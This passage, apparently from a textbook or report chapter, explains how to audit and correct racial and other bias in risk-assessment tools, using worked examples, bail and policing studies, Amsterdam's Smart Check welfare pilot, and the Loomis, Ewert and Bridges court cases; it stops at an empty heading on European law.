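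Researchers have kept using the Broward data anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* uses it to allow comparison with earlier work, and notes that the ground truth is missing. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) is a later example. A shared dataset makes methods easier to compare, but equalising error rates in predicting arrests in one Florida county is little evidence that a method would make another court fairer.

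### People who never enter the records

Police records cover people whom officers stopped, but not people whom officers saw and left alone. If officers discriminate when deciding whom to stop, a study that uses these records to examine how they treat people after stopping them can understate discrimination or miss it. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed this in their 2020 article *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*.

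Suppose officers in the invented county see 1,000 people from each group and have strong grounds to suspect 100 in each. They stop all 200, and also stop 300 others from B on weak grounds. They search 50% of the people stopped on strong grounds in A, 60% of those in B, and 10% of the people stopped on weak grounds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People stopped | 100 | 400 |
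| People searched | 50 | 90 |
| Searches as a share of stops | 50% | 22.5% |
| Searches as a share of people seen | 5% | 9% |

The officers treat B more harshly at both stages. But a researcher who has only the records of stops will see that the officers searched half of the people they stopped from A and fewer than a quarter of those they stopped from B. B's search rate is lower because the 300 unjustified stops added people whom the officers had little reason to search.

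Comparing stops with equally strong grounds would reveal the discrimination in searches, provided the officers recorded their reasons honestly, but it would not reveal the extra stops. An audit of a search tool has the same problem if it tests the tool only on people officers stopped. To examine the stops themselves, researchers need an independent count of the people officers could have stopped, as in the study that used mobile phones to measure speeding.

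### Learning from lenient judges

Data from after arrest have a similar gap, because the outcomes of detained defendants are missing. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used differences between New York City's bail judges to fill this gap.

They define misconduct as missing court or getting a new arrest before trial. A defendant has misconduct potential if he would do either when released. The question is whether an algorithm recommends release at the same rate for white and Black defendants with equal misconduct potential. Their measure of discrimination is

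$$\Delta = (a_w - a_b)(1-\mu) + (b_w - b_b)\mu$$

Here $a$ is the share recommended for release among people without misconduct potential, and $b$ is the same share among people with it. The subscripts stand for white and Black defendants, and $\mu$ is the share of all defendants with misconduct potential. A positive $\Delta$ means the algorithm favours white defendants.

Nobody can count $a$ and $b$ directly, because judges detain some of the people concerned. The method estimates them as follows:

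1. Find a court that assigns judges by rota. Each judge then sees a comparable mix of defendants at a given time and courthouse, so differences between judges' results come from the judges.
2. For each judge and each race, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
3. Plot the two figures for all the judges. Lenient judges usually have higher misconduct rates, since they release riskier people.
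4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everybody would have no missing outcomes, so the misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for the whole group. Call it $\mu_r$ for race $r$.
5. Do the same for the share of released people who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released. This gives $\rho_r$, the share of the whole group who have misconduct potential and a recommendation for release.
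6. Calculate the missing rates:

$$b_r = \frac{\rho_r}{\mu_r} \qquad a_r = \frac{\text{share recommended for release} - \rho_r}{1-\mu_r}$$

The earlier example of 300 defendants with identical files shows how the extrapolation works. One judge released the safest third, and 10% of them missed court. Another released two-thirds, and 20% missed court. If a rota gave these judges comparable defendants, a straight line through their results would reach 30%, the true average, at a release rate of 100%.

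The line would be wrong if the riskiest third had an 80% chance of missing court instead of 50%. The true average would then be 40%, but the two judges' records would not change. Extrapolation is safer when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line does not have to extend as far.

New York has several judges who release a high share of defendants. Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, assigned to 268 judges. They trained an algorithm on the released defendants, without using race, ethnicity or gender, and set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants had misconduct potential.

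The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for about three-quarters of the overall gap of 10.4 points. A simpler model resembling a widely used pretrial tool produced a similar gap of 6.7 points.

Most of the difference was among people who would commit misconduct. The estimates of $\rho$ were 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these by $\mu$ gives the share of defendants with misconduct potential whom the algorithm would release, which is about 65% for white defendants and 49% for Black defendants. The gap among people without misconduct potential was much smaller and could be due to chance.

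The team also ran the test on released defendants alone. This lowered the estimate by 1.2 points, so selective labels hid little of the disparity in this setting. The problem could be greater in a court that releases far fewer people.

The companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021), applied the same reasoning to the judges. Its most conservative estimate was that they released white defendants at a rate 4.2 percentage points higher than Black defendants with equal misconduct potential. The algorithm's gap therefore seems larger than that of the judges whose records it learned from, although the two estimates may not be exactly comparable.

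### How far to trust the New York result

The study's definition of discrimination is its most debatable part. It compares people who would have the same outcome, which amounts to comparing error rates. Since the estimated base rates differ between groups, Chouldechova's formula implies that an accurate, calibrated algorithm would probably fail this test too. Arnold and colleagues accept this and deliberately count accurate predictions as discrimination when they treat equally qualified people differently. A supporter of Northpointe's position could agree with every number in the study and still deny that the algorithm is biased.

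The estimates also depend on the shape of the line. In the companion paper, the estimate of Black defendants' misconduct potential is 40.0% with a straight line and 43.6% with a more flexible curve. The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whether to release people. If lenient judges also set conditions that make defendants more likely to return to court, for example, the comparison between judges will mix the effect of release with the effect of those conditions.

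Finally, the method still relies on recorded misconduct. It fills in outcomes for people whom judges detained, but those outcomes include arrests. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant may have "misconduct potential" for conduct that would never lead to a white defendant's arrest. In the invented county, even if a judge released everybody, the records would show rearrest rates of 18% and 12%. The companion paper says that its measure takes any such earlier discrimination as given. Decisions could therefore still reflect discrimination from elsewhere in the system even if the result were zero.

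### How much label bias would change the verdict?

An auditor who cannot measure unrecorded offending can at least calculate how much of it would overturn a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this idea to COMPAS. They first treated the records for Black defendants as complete and supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. They made this unrealistic assumption to simplify the explanation. The result depends on how much more offending goes unrecorded in one group than in the other.

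If 12% of the white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two groups would have the same true reoffending rate. In ProPublica's table, that means moving about 294 white people from "no new arrest" to "reoffended". The results depend on which scores those people had:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% | 63% |
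| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if all the hidden reoffenders had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, if they all had high scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |

No arrangement of the 294 people makes the white error rates equal to the Black ones. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that the gap results only from different base rates. If the true base rates were equal and only the records differed, the gap would remain, and in most arrangements it would be larger.

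The finding that COMPAS was calibrated was fragile. In one statistical test, 20 hidden white reoffenders were enough to reverse it if they all had a score of 8, an extreme arrangement chosen to do as much damage as possible. When the team kept the hidden reoffenders from clustering so heavily in one score, the number rose only to 30. In a different test, calibration could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and at about 7% it would fail regardless of their scores.

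Accounting for label bias can also overturn a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that it overstated the risk of rearrest for white defendants relative to Black defendants. But if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, and their risk scores were distributed in a particular way, the tool could have been calibrated for actual reoffending.

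These calculations cannot show how many hidden reoffenders exist, so an auditor needs outside evidence. The evidence on drug offences suggests that white offenders are more likely to escape arrest, but the study of violent incidents in 16 states found that Black offenders are. An auditor testing a tool that predicts violence should therefore also test the effect of counting more Black defendants as reoffenders. Surveys can help set a reasonable range for the number of hidden reoffenders, and assumptions about who escapes arrest can narrow the results further.

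### Bounds when outcomes are missing

The same approach works for selective labels. Suppose a bail tool scores 300 people and a judge releases 200 of them. Of those released, 160 come to court, including 25 the tool had marked as high risk. The observed false positive rate is 25 out of 160, or 16%. The tool also marked 80 of the 100 detained people as high risk.

If those 80 would all have come to court and the other 20 detained people would not have, the true false positive rate is 105 out of 240, or 44%. If only the other 20 would have come, it is 25 out of 180, or 14%. The auditor cannot narrow this range from the records alone. If another group's range is 20% to 35%, the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher rate.

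Rambachan and colleagues (2025) give ranges like these for measures of a tool's performance under different assumptions about how officials chose whose outcomes to observe.

Comparing two tools can be easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. Suppose the current tool is wrong about 200 of 800 released people and an alternative is wrong about 150. Another 200 people were detained, so their outcomes are missing, but both tools make the same prediction for each of them. The current tool makes between 200 and 400 errors in total, and the alternative makes between 150 and 350. The ranges overlap, but the alternative makes 50 fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are, because both tools are right or wrong about the same detained people. If the tools disagreed about 30 of the detained people, the alternative would still make at least 20 fewer errors.

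*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this kind of comparison, using each algorithm's error rate in each group and how unequally it treats the groups. An existing tool is hard to justify if another would be at least as good on every measure and better on one. The paper gives a test for whether the existing tool could be among the best available under some possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

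This guarantee requires no assumption about why judges released some people and not others, but it depends on defining fairness as giving each group the favourable recommendation at similar rates. An auditor can calculate those rates without knowing anyone's outcome. Chouldechova considers similar rates hard to justify as a fairness standard for predicting reoffending. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real court data, so it is unclear how often the method would find a better tool.

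### Choosing a test

The right test depends on which fault an auditor suspects. A calibration check on arrest records is close to useless for detecting unequal policing, however large the sample. If detention may have hidden some outcomes, a rota of judges may provide the missing information, but a court with only one or two judges will have to rely on bounds on those outcomes.

| Test | What it can detect | What it needs |
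|---|---|---|
| Calibration by group | The same score means different rates of the recorded outcome in different groups | A representative sample, and outcomes recorded equally well in each group |
| False positive and false negative rates by group | The tool's mistakes fall more heavily on one group | The same, plus a threshold that matches how the court uses the scores |
| Comparison with everyone whom officers could have stopped | Discrimination in who enters the records | An independent count of those people |
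| Extrapolation from lenient judges | Unequal recommendations for people with equal misconduct potential, including detained people | Quasi-random assignment, some very lenient judges, a line of the right shape, and arrests that reflect misconduct equally well in each group |
| Adding hidden reoffenders | A verdict that a small amount of label bias would overturn | A plausible range for how many offenders in each group escaped arrest |
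| Bounds on missing outcomes | A disparity, or a better alternative, that exists whatever the detained would have done | Accurate labels for the people whose outcomes are known |

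## Correcting the data or the model

When a test shows a gap between groups, a developer can try to correct it by collecting better records, reweighting the existing ones, dropping or adjusting inputs, adding constraints when fitting the model, or changing the scores or thresholds afterwards. Each correction depends on an assumption about where the gap came from, and if that assumption is wrong, the correction can make the tool worse.

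### Estimating what the records miss

The invented county's files contain 180 recorded reoffenders from group A and 120 from group B. A developer who knew how much reoffending the police record could work backwards by dividing each figure by the group's recording rate. With the true rates of 60% in A and 40% in B, this gives 300 reoffenders in each group, which is correct. Other assumptions give very different answers:

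| Assumed recording rates (A and B) | Estimated reoffenders in A | Estimated reoffenders in B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (the truth) | 300 | 300 |
| 50% and 50% | 360 | 240 |
| 70% and 30% | 257 | 400 |
| 30% and 20% | 600 | 600 |

Assuming equal recording leaves A looking 50% riskier than B, as in the raw files. Exaggerating the difference in policing makes B look riskier than A. In the last row, the ratio between the two recording rates is right, but both rates are half what they should be. A tool with this correction would treat the groups equally but double everyone's estimated risk, so a court with a fixed threshold would flag far too many people.

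The county could estimate the recording rates by asking a random sample of people, in confidence, whether they have reoffended. If 100 people from A answer honestly and 30 say yes, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true number of reoffenders in A could plausibly be anywhere from 210 to 390. A larger sample would narrow this range, but it would not correct the bias if people who have reoffended are more likely to refuse to answer.

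### Reweighting the records

Reweighting applies the same correction to the training data. Each recorded reoffender in A gets a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67, so the 180 reoffenders count as 300. The other 820 people get a weight of 0.85, which keeps the total at 1,000. In B the weights are 2.5 and 0.80. The average score is then 30% in both groups.

Individual scores are less accurate. Someone in A with a 60% risk of reoffending has a 36% chance of being recorded as a reoffender. A model trained with these weights would score him at about 52%, whereas dividing his original score by 0.6 gives the correct 60%.

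In a common kind of reweighting, the developer ignores recording rates and chooses weights that give every group the same share of bad outcomes. In the county's files, 15% of people are recorded reoffenders. Weights of 0.83 for recorded reoffenders in A and 1.25 for those in B, with small changes for everyone else, bring both groups to 15%. This treats the whole gap between the groups as an error in the records, so it gets their relative risk right only if they reoffend at the same rate.

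Even then, reweighting can fail. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example in which two distortions cancel out in the reoffending rate. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, and the records for group A are complete. In group B, all 250 reoffenders are in the data, but police record only 125 of them as reoffending, and only a third of the 750 people who don't reoffend are included. The data then contain 500 people from B, 125 of them recorded as reoffenders. The recorded rate is 25% in both groups, so reweighting changes nothing, although half of B's reoffenders are mislabeled.

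### Removing racial gaps from the inputs

Leaving race out of a model may not help much, so in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) adjust the other inputs instead. They compare defendants with the same misconduct potential, as they did in their earlier audit of New York bail decisions.

Let $Y^*$ be 1 for defendants who would miss court or get a new arrest if released, and 0 for others. Let $G$ be 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the tool's score. The measure of discrimination is $\Delta$ in this regression:

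$$\hat{Y} = \alpha + \Delta G + \phi Y^* + \varepsilon$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.02, Black defendants score 2 percentage points higher on average than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

The method applies to scores that are weighted sums of inputs, $\hat{Y} = \sum_k \beta_k X_k$, as in most pretrial tools. Each input has its own gap, $\Gamma_k$, among people with the same potential:

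$$X_k = \mu_k + \Gamma_k G + \psi_k Y^* + \nu_k$$

Substituting this into the formula for the score and collecting the terms with $G$ gives

$$\Delta = \sum_k \Gamma_k \beta_k$$

So the discrimination in the score is the sum of the input gaps, each multiplied by the weight that the tool gives the input. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Input | Gap between Black and white defendants with equal potential | Weight in the tool | Effect on the score gap |
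|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony conviction | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 points |
| Number of missed hearings | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.0 points |
| Drink-driving charge | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.3 points |
| Total | | | 2.1 points |

The drink-driving charge adds to the gap because the tool treats it as a sign of lower risk and fewer Black defendants have one.

The correction subtracts each gap from the inputs of Black defendants:

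$$\tilde{X}_k = X_k - \Gamma_k G$$

A prior felony conviction would then count as 0.92 for a Black defendant and 1 for a white defendant, and no prior felony conviction would count as −0.08 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white defendant. The developer refits the model on the adjusted inputs. Because none of these inputs has a racial gap among people with equal potential, a weighted sum of them can't have one either.

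An older method removes the whole average difference between the races from each input. This generally leaves a racial gap among people with equal misconduct potential, unless the races have the same average potential. The developer can instead leave the inputs unchanged and choose weights that make the gaps cancel out, or subtract $\Delta$ from every Black defendant's final score, which also works for more complicated models. The team's own three versions were about equally accurate in New York.

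To calculate the gaps, the developer needs the overall rate of misconduct potential and its relationship with race and with each input. These can't be measured directly because nobody knows $Y^*$ for detained defendants, so Arnold and colleagues estimated them by extrapolating from lenient judges, as in their audit.

Nearly all of the 12 inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of white defendants with equal potential. A conventional model trained on released defendants had a gap of 2.5 percentage points, which the correction removed. The corrected model also had a 12.1% lower mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome.

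The team calls this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from estimating the missing outcomes, which cut the error by about 12.5% and had little effect on the racial gap. Removing the gap then reversed a small part of that improvement.

The conventional model was also a weak baseline, with a mean squared error of 0.24. By the team's earlier estimates, roughly 39% of defendants had misconduct potential, and giving every defendant a score of 39% would also produce an error of about 0.24.

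The method has the same requirements as the audit, including judges who receive comparable cases and some who release nearly everyone. In New York, some judges released at least 85% of defendants. When the team built the correction from released defendants alone, little discrimination remained. A court whose judges don't receive comparable cases could therefore try this version, but it would have no equally good way to check the result, and the correction might work less well where judges release fewer people.

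Like the audit, the correction relies on recorded arrests as an accurate measure of crime, though the New York results were similar when the team predicted only missed court dates. The correction also requires the tool to use each defendant's race, which may be illegal.

### Training on one group only

The criminologist Richard Berk and his colleagues have proposed the more drastic correction of training the tool only on white defendants and using the resulting formula for everyone. If police treat white people less harshly, white defendants' records may be less distorted. The tool would score Black defendants as if they were white.

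In the invented county, this would mean training the formula on group B, whose offences the police record less often. The formula could no longer learn that people in A are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. But someone in A who committed 10 past offences has about six arrests on file. Someone in B with six arrests would have committed about 15 offences, so the formula would score the person in A as if he had committed 15.

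Berk and his colleagues therefore add a second step that shifts Black defendants' inputs until their distribution matches that of white defendants, so that the two groups get about the same range of scores. This is fair to both groups if they offend at the same rate, but it hides a real difference if they don't. In the county, it would also leave the average score at 12%, because police miss 60% of B's reoffenders.

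### Constraining the fitting

A developer can also constrain the fitting procedure so that it can't choose a rule that treats the groups too differently. This normally makes the model fit the data less well. But when the data are biased, the rule that fits them best may not be the most accurate one in reality, and Blum and Stangl prove that a constraint can sometimes recover the most accurate rule.

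They study a constraint called equal opportunity. In a reoffending tool, it requires the model to flag the same share of recorded reoffenders in each group. Suppose 250 people in each group have files that indicate a 90% risk of reoffending, and the other 750 have a 10% risk. Each group then has 300 reoffenders, and the best rule flags the 250 risky files. Police record every reoffender in A but only 40% of those in B:

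| | A, risky files | A, other files | B, risky files | B, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 250 | 750 | 250 | 750 |
| Reoffenders | 225 | 75 | 225 | 75 |
| Recorded reoffenders | 225 | 75 | 90 | 30 |

Without a constraint, the fitting procedure selects the rule that makes the fewest mistakes according to the records. That rule flags the risky files in A and nobody in B, because most people with risky files in B have no recorded offence. The constraint excludes this rule because it would catch 75% of A's recorded reoffenders and none of B's. Flagging nobody in either group satisfies the constraint but makes 420 apparent mistakes. Flagging the risky files in both groups also satisfies it and makes only 290, so the procedure selects that rule, which is the right one.

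The theorem also covers data in which some members of B are missing. If B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, the constraint works however strong the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled reoffenders from B remain in the data. But the proof assumes unlimited data, accurate records for A, and a best rule that flags the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in both.

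The result depends on these assumptions. If police record only 60% of A's reoffenders, as they do in the original county, flagging the risky files in both groups makes 350 apparent mistakes and flagging nobody makes 300, so the fitting procedure would flag nobody. If instead B's records are complete and its risky files really carry a 36% risk, the developer would see the same records as in the table. The constraint would again flag all 250 people with risky files in B, although 160 of them would not reoffend.

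A different constraint can also spoil the result. Suppose the developer requires equal false positive rates as well. According to the records, the right rule wrongly flags 25 of 700 people in A and 160 of 880 in B, because B's unrecorded reoffenders count as false positives when the rule flags them. The right rule would therefore fail the stricter constraint. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theory to other constraints and kinds of data, but the best rule must still be fair to begin with.

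### Does fairness cost accuracy in COMPAS?

Law professor Ignacio Cofone and information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai make a related argument about a real tool, COMPAS, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that a fairness constraint may make COMPAS worse at predicting rearrest, but rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, so the public need not be any less safe. This is sound in principle, but it requires the constraint to change the scores by about as much as biased arrests have distorted them. They accept that the constraint could correct too much or too little.

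Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used several statistical methods to compare Black people with similar people of other races in ProPublica's data. They estimate that race raised COMPAS scores by 12% to 19%. They then trained a simple model on the data. Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that such models make existing bias worse.

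The first estimate measures the effect of race only if the comparison accounts for everything else that affects the score. The article describes controlling for criminal history, but its list of variables does not include prior arrests. The list does include the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score itself. The data also combine scores for three risks: missing court, reoffending and violence.

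The second result is also less informative than it seems, because the labels in the data are COMPAS's own scores, so the model was learning to imitate COMPAS rather than to predict arrests. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions could explain some of the amplification. If 60% of people with one kind of file have high scores and 40% of people with another kind do, a model that picks the more likely label will rate everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

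The test of the constraint is the weakest part of the article. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required the model to rate equal shares of each group as low risk, then checked its predictions against the later records of 1,244 people. The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, but the counts closely match the known rearrest rates if "positive" means low risk. On that reading, the constrained model rated 98% of people low risk and identified only 20 of the 441 who were arrested again, compared with 210 without the constraint.

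A second version, designed to equalise error rates, identified 180 of the 441, compared with 290 without the constraint. Some of the people these models missed may have been arrested only because police watched them more closely, but the number cannot be determined from the data. This experiment does little to support the argument that fairness need not reduce public safety, though the argument may still be right.

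### Changing scores or thresholds

The developer can also leave the model alone and use a different threshold for each group. Suppose the invented county wants to flag people whose true risk is above 25%. With recording rates of 60% and 40%, a true risk of 25% corresponds to a score of 15% in A and 10% in B. This is equivalent to dividing each group's scores by its recording rate, so it depends on the same two rates.

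Another approach is to choose thresholds that equalise an error rate in the available data. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show how this can fail when past decisions determined who entered the data. Suppose each group has 400 people who would return to court if released, 100 at each of the risk scores 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A judge releases all of these people in A, but only those with scores of 10% or 20% in B. The developer wants the tool to release half of the people who would return in each group, but can only check this on people the judge released:

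| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would return to court | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, released by the judge | 400 | 200 |
| Highest score the tool releases | 20% | 10% |
| Share released, measured in the data | 50% | 50% |
| Share released among all 400 | 50% | 25% |

The tool passes the developer's test but still treats B more harshly, because the judge's strictness removed higher-scoring members of B from the data. This problem is separate from bias reversal, since the scores here are accurate.

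In general, the unfairness that remains is the difference between the errors in the two measured rates:

$$\text{remaining gap} = (\text{true}_A - \text{measured}_A) - (\text{true}_B - \text{measured}_B)$$

In the example this is $(50-50)-(25-50)$, or 25 percentage points. Kallus and Zhou prove that if past officials' decisions distorted the scores in the data in this way, the correction will tend to disadvantage the group those officials treated more harshly. The distortion can go in the same direction for both groups, as long as it is sufficiently larger for one of them.

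To correct this, they reweight the data to match the population the tool will score, and then measure the error rates. A court also has files on detained defendants, so it could use the same weights as for training on released defendants. These weights have the same limits, so they could not fix the example above, where the judge released nobody from B with a score of 30% or 40%.

Kallus and Zhou also tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and imagined police using it to choose whom to stop. They set the thresholds so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people in each racial group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the figure stayed at 11% for non-Hispanic white people but rose to 14% for non-Hispanic Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and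 20% for white Hispanic people.

The exact figures are not reliable. Police do not keep files on people they do not stop, so the researchers could adjust only for race and precinct. They assumed that residents would look as suspicious as the people of the same race whom police had stopped in the same precinct.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a real tool and then tested it on people applying for welfare. A caseworker normally checks each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

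The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with the data. The label "investigation worthy" depended partly on officials' subjective judgement, and more than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

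For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

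Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

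The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last row shows that the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

Amsterdam then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among the cases worth investigating, and did the opposite among the other cases. In a second test on the 2021–22 applications, the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

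The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table widened, and so did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

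The city went ahead with a live pilot, which processed nearly 1,600 applications. It ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the tool. The bias was now reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

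The model had learned from data in which over half the cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. Raising the threshold could have fixed that problem. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the gap would be only 18 people, which chance could easily produce. If the model made more mistakes overall, chance would be a less convincing explanation. The published analysis also relied on the city to run the tests, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

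The project team wanted about one more year to improve the model. But the team's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias".

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It returned to caseworkers, although its tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. By mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

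## Deciding whether a tool may and should be used

Amsterdam gave up Smart Check by choice. Elsewhere, people have challenged a tool in court, partly because the officials who relied on it did not know whether its data suited the people they used it on.

### Three court cases

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial risk, reoffending and violence. The report containing the scores warned against using them to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

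Loomis's expert witness objected that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis could not check how the tool weighed his answers because its developer treated the weighting as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. Judges may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Any report containing the scores must also carry four warnings:

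- The developer has kept the weights secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it in Wisconsin.
- Some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings cover real problems but include no instructions for dealing with them. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority offenders does not learn whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. The limits are also hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and a defendant can rarely disprove such a claim.

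The court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the answer that he had 12 previous arrests. A defendant can then correct a wrong answer, but he cannot tell from his answers whether the developer trained the tool on data from suitable people.

Canada's prison service used five psychological and statistical tools, including a checklist for psychopathy, to assess Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences. The results influenced his security level and the service's decisions on whether to recommend parole. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. An expert testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people but could not say whether the difference was trivial or serious. The prison service had known of the concern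 since 2000 but had never investigated it for these tools.

Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. An appeal court rejected Ewert's claim because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). It held that Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check the tools' accuracy, not that they were inaccurate. To keep using them, the service had to research how well they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges thought the law required the service only to keep accurate records of the scores.

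Ewert's constitutional claims failed. The court rejected his equality claim because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. However, the prison service had not done the research that might have supplied such evidence.

The British case raised the same issue, though it concerned facial recognition rather than risk scores. South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. The manufacturer said its training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but withheld the details as commercially sensitive.

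A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of the alerts, 124 were false matches for men and 84 were false matches for women. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) explained why this could not settle the matter. The force had deleted the data on people who passed without triggering an alert, as a privacy safeguard, so nobody knew how many men and women the cameras had scanned. The missing numbers could change the conclusion:

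| People scanned who were not on the watchlist | False matches among men | False matches among women |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 men and 10,000 women | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 men and 5,000 women | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The review was even less informative about race, because only about five of the 290 alerts involved anyone the officer had not classed as "white north European".

The court held that the police had breached the equality duty by never trying to find out, either directly or through an independent test, whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was in fact biased. The manufacturer's wish for secrecy was understandable, but it did not excuse the force from this duty. Having officers check each match before acting was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces.

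Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the dilemma in *Bridges* as whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination. Ewert and Bridges won on this point because, in each case, a statute placed a duty on the public body. Loomis relied on his constitutional right to due process, and the court required only warnings. A challenge to untested data therefore seems more likely to succeed where a statute requires officials to check.

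### What European law will require

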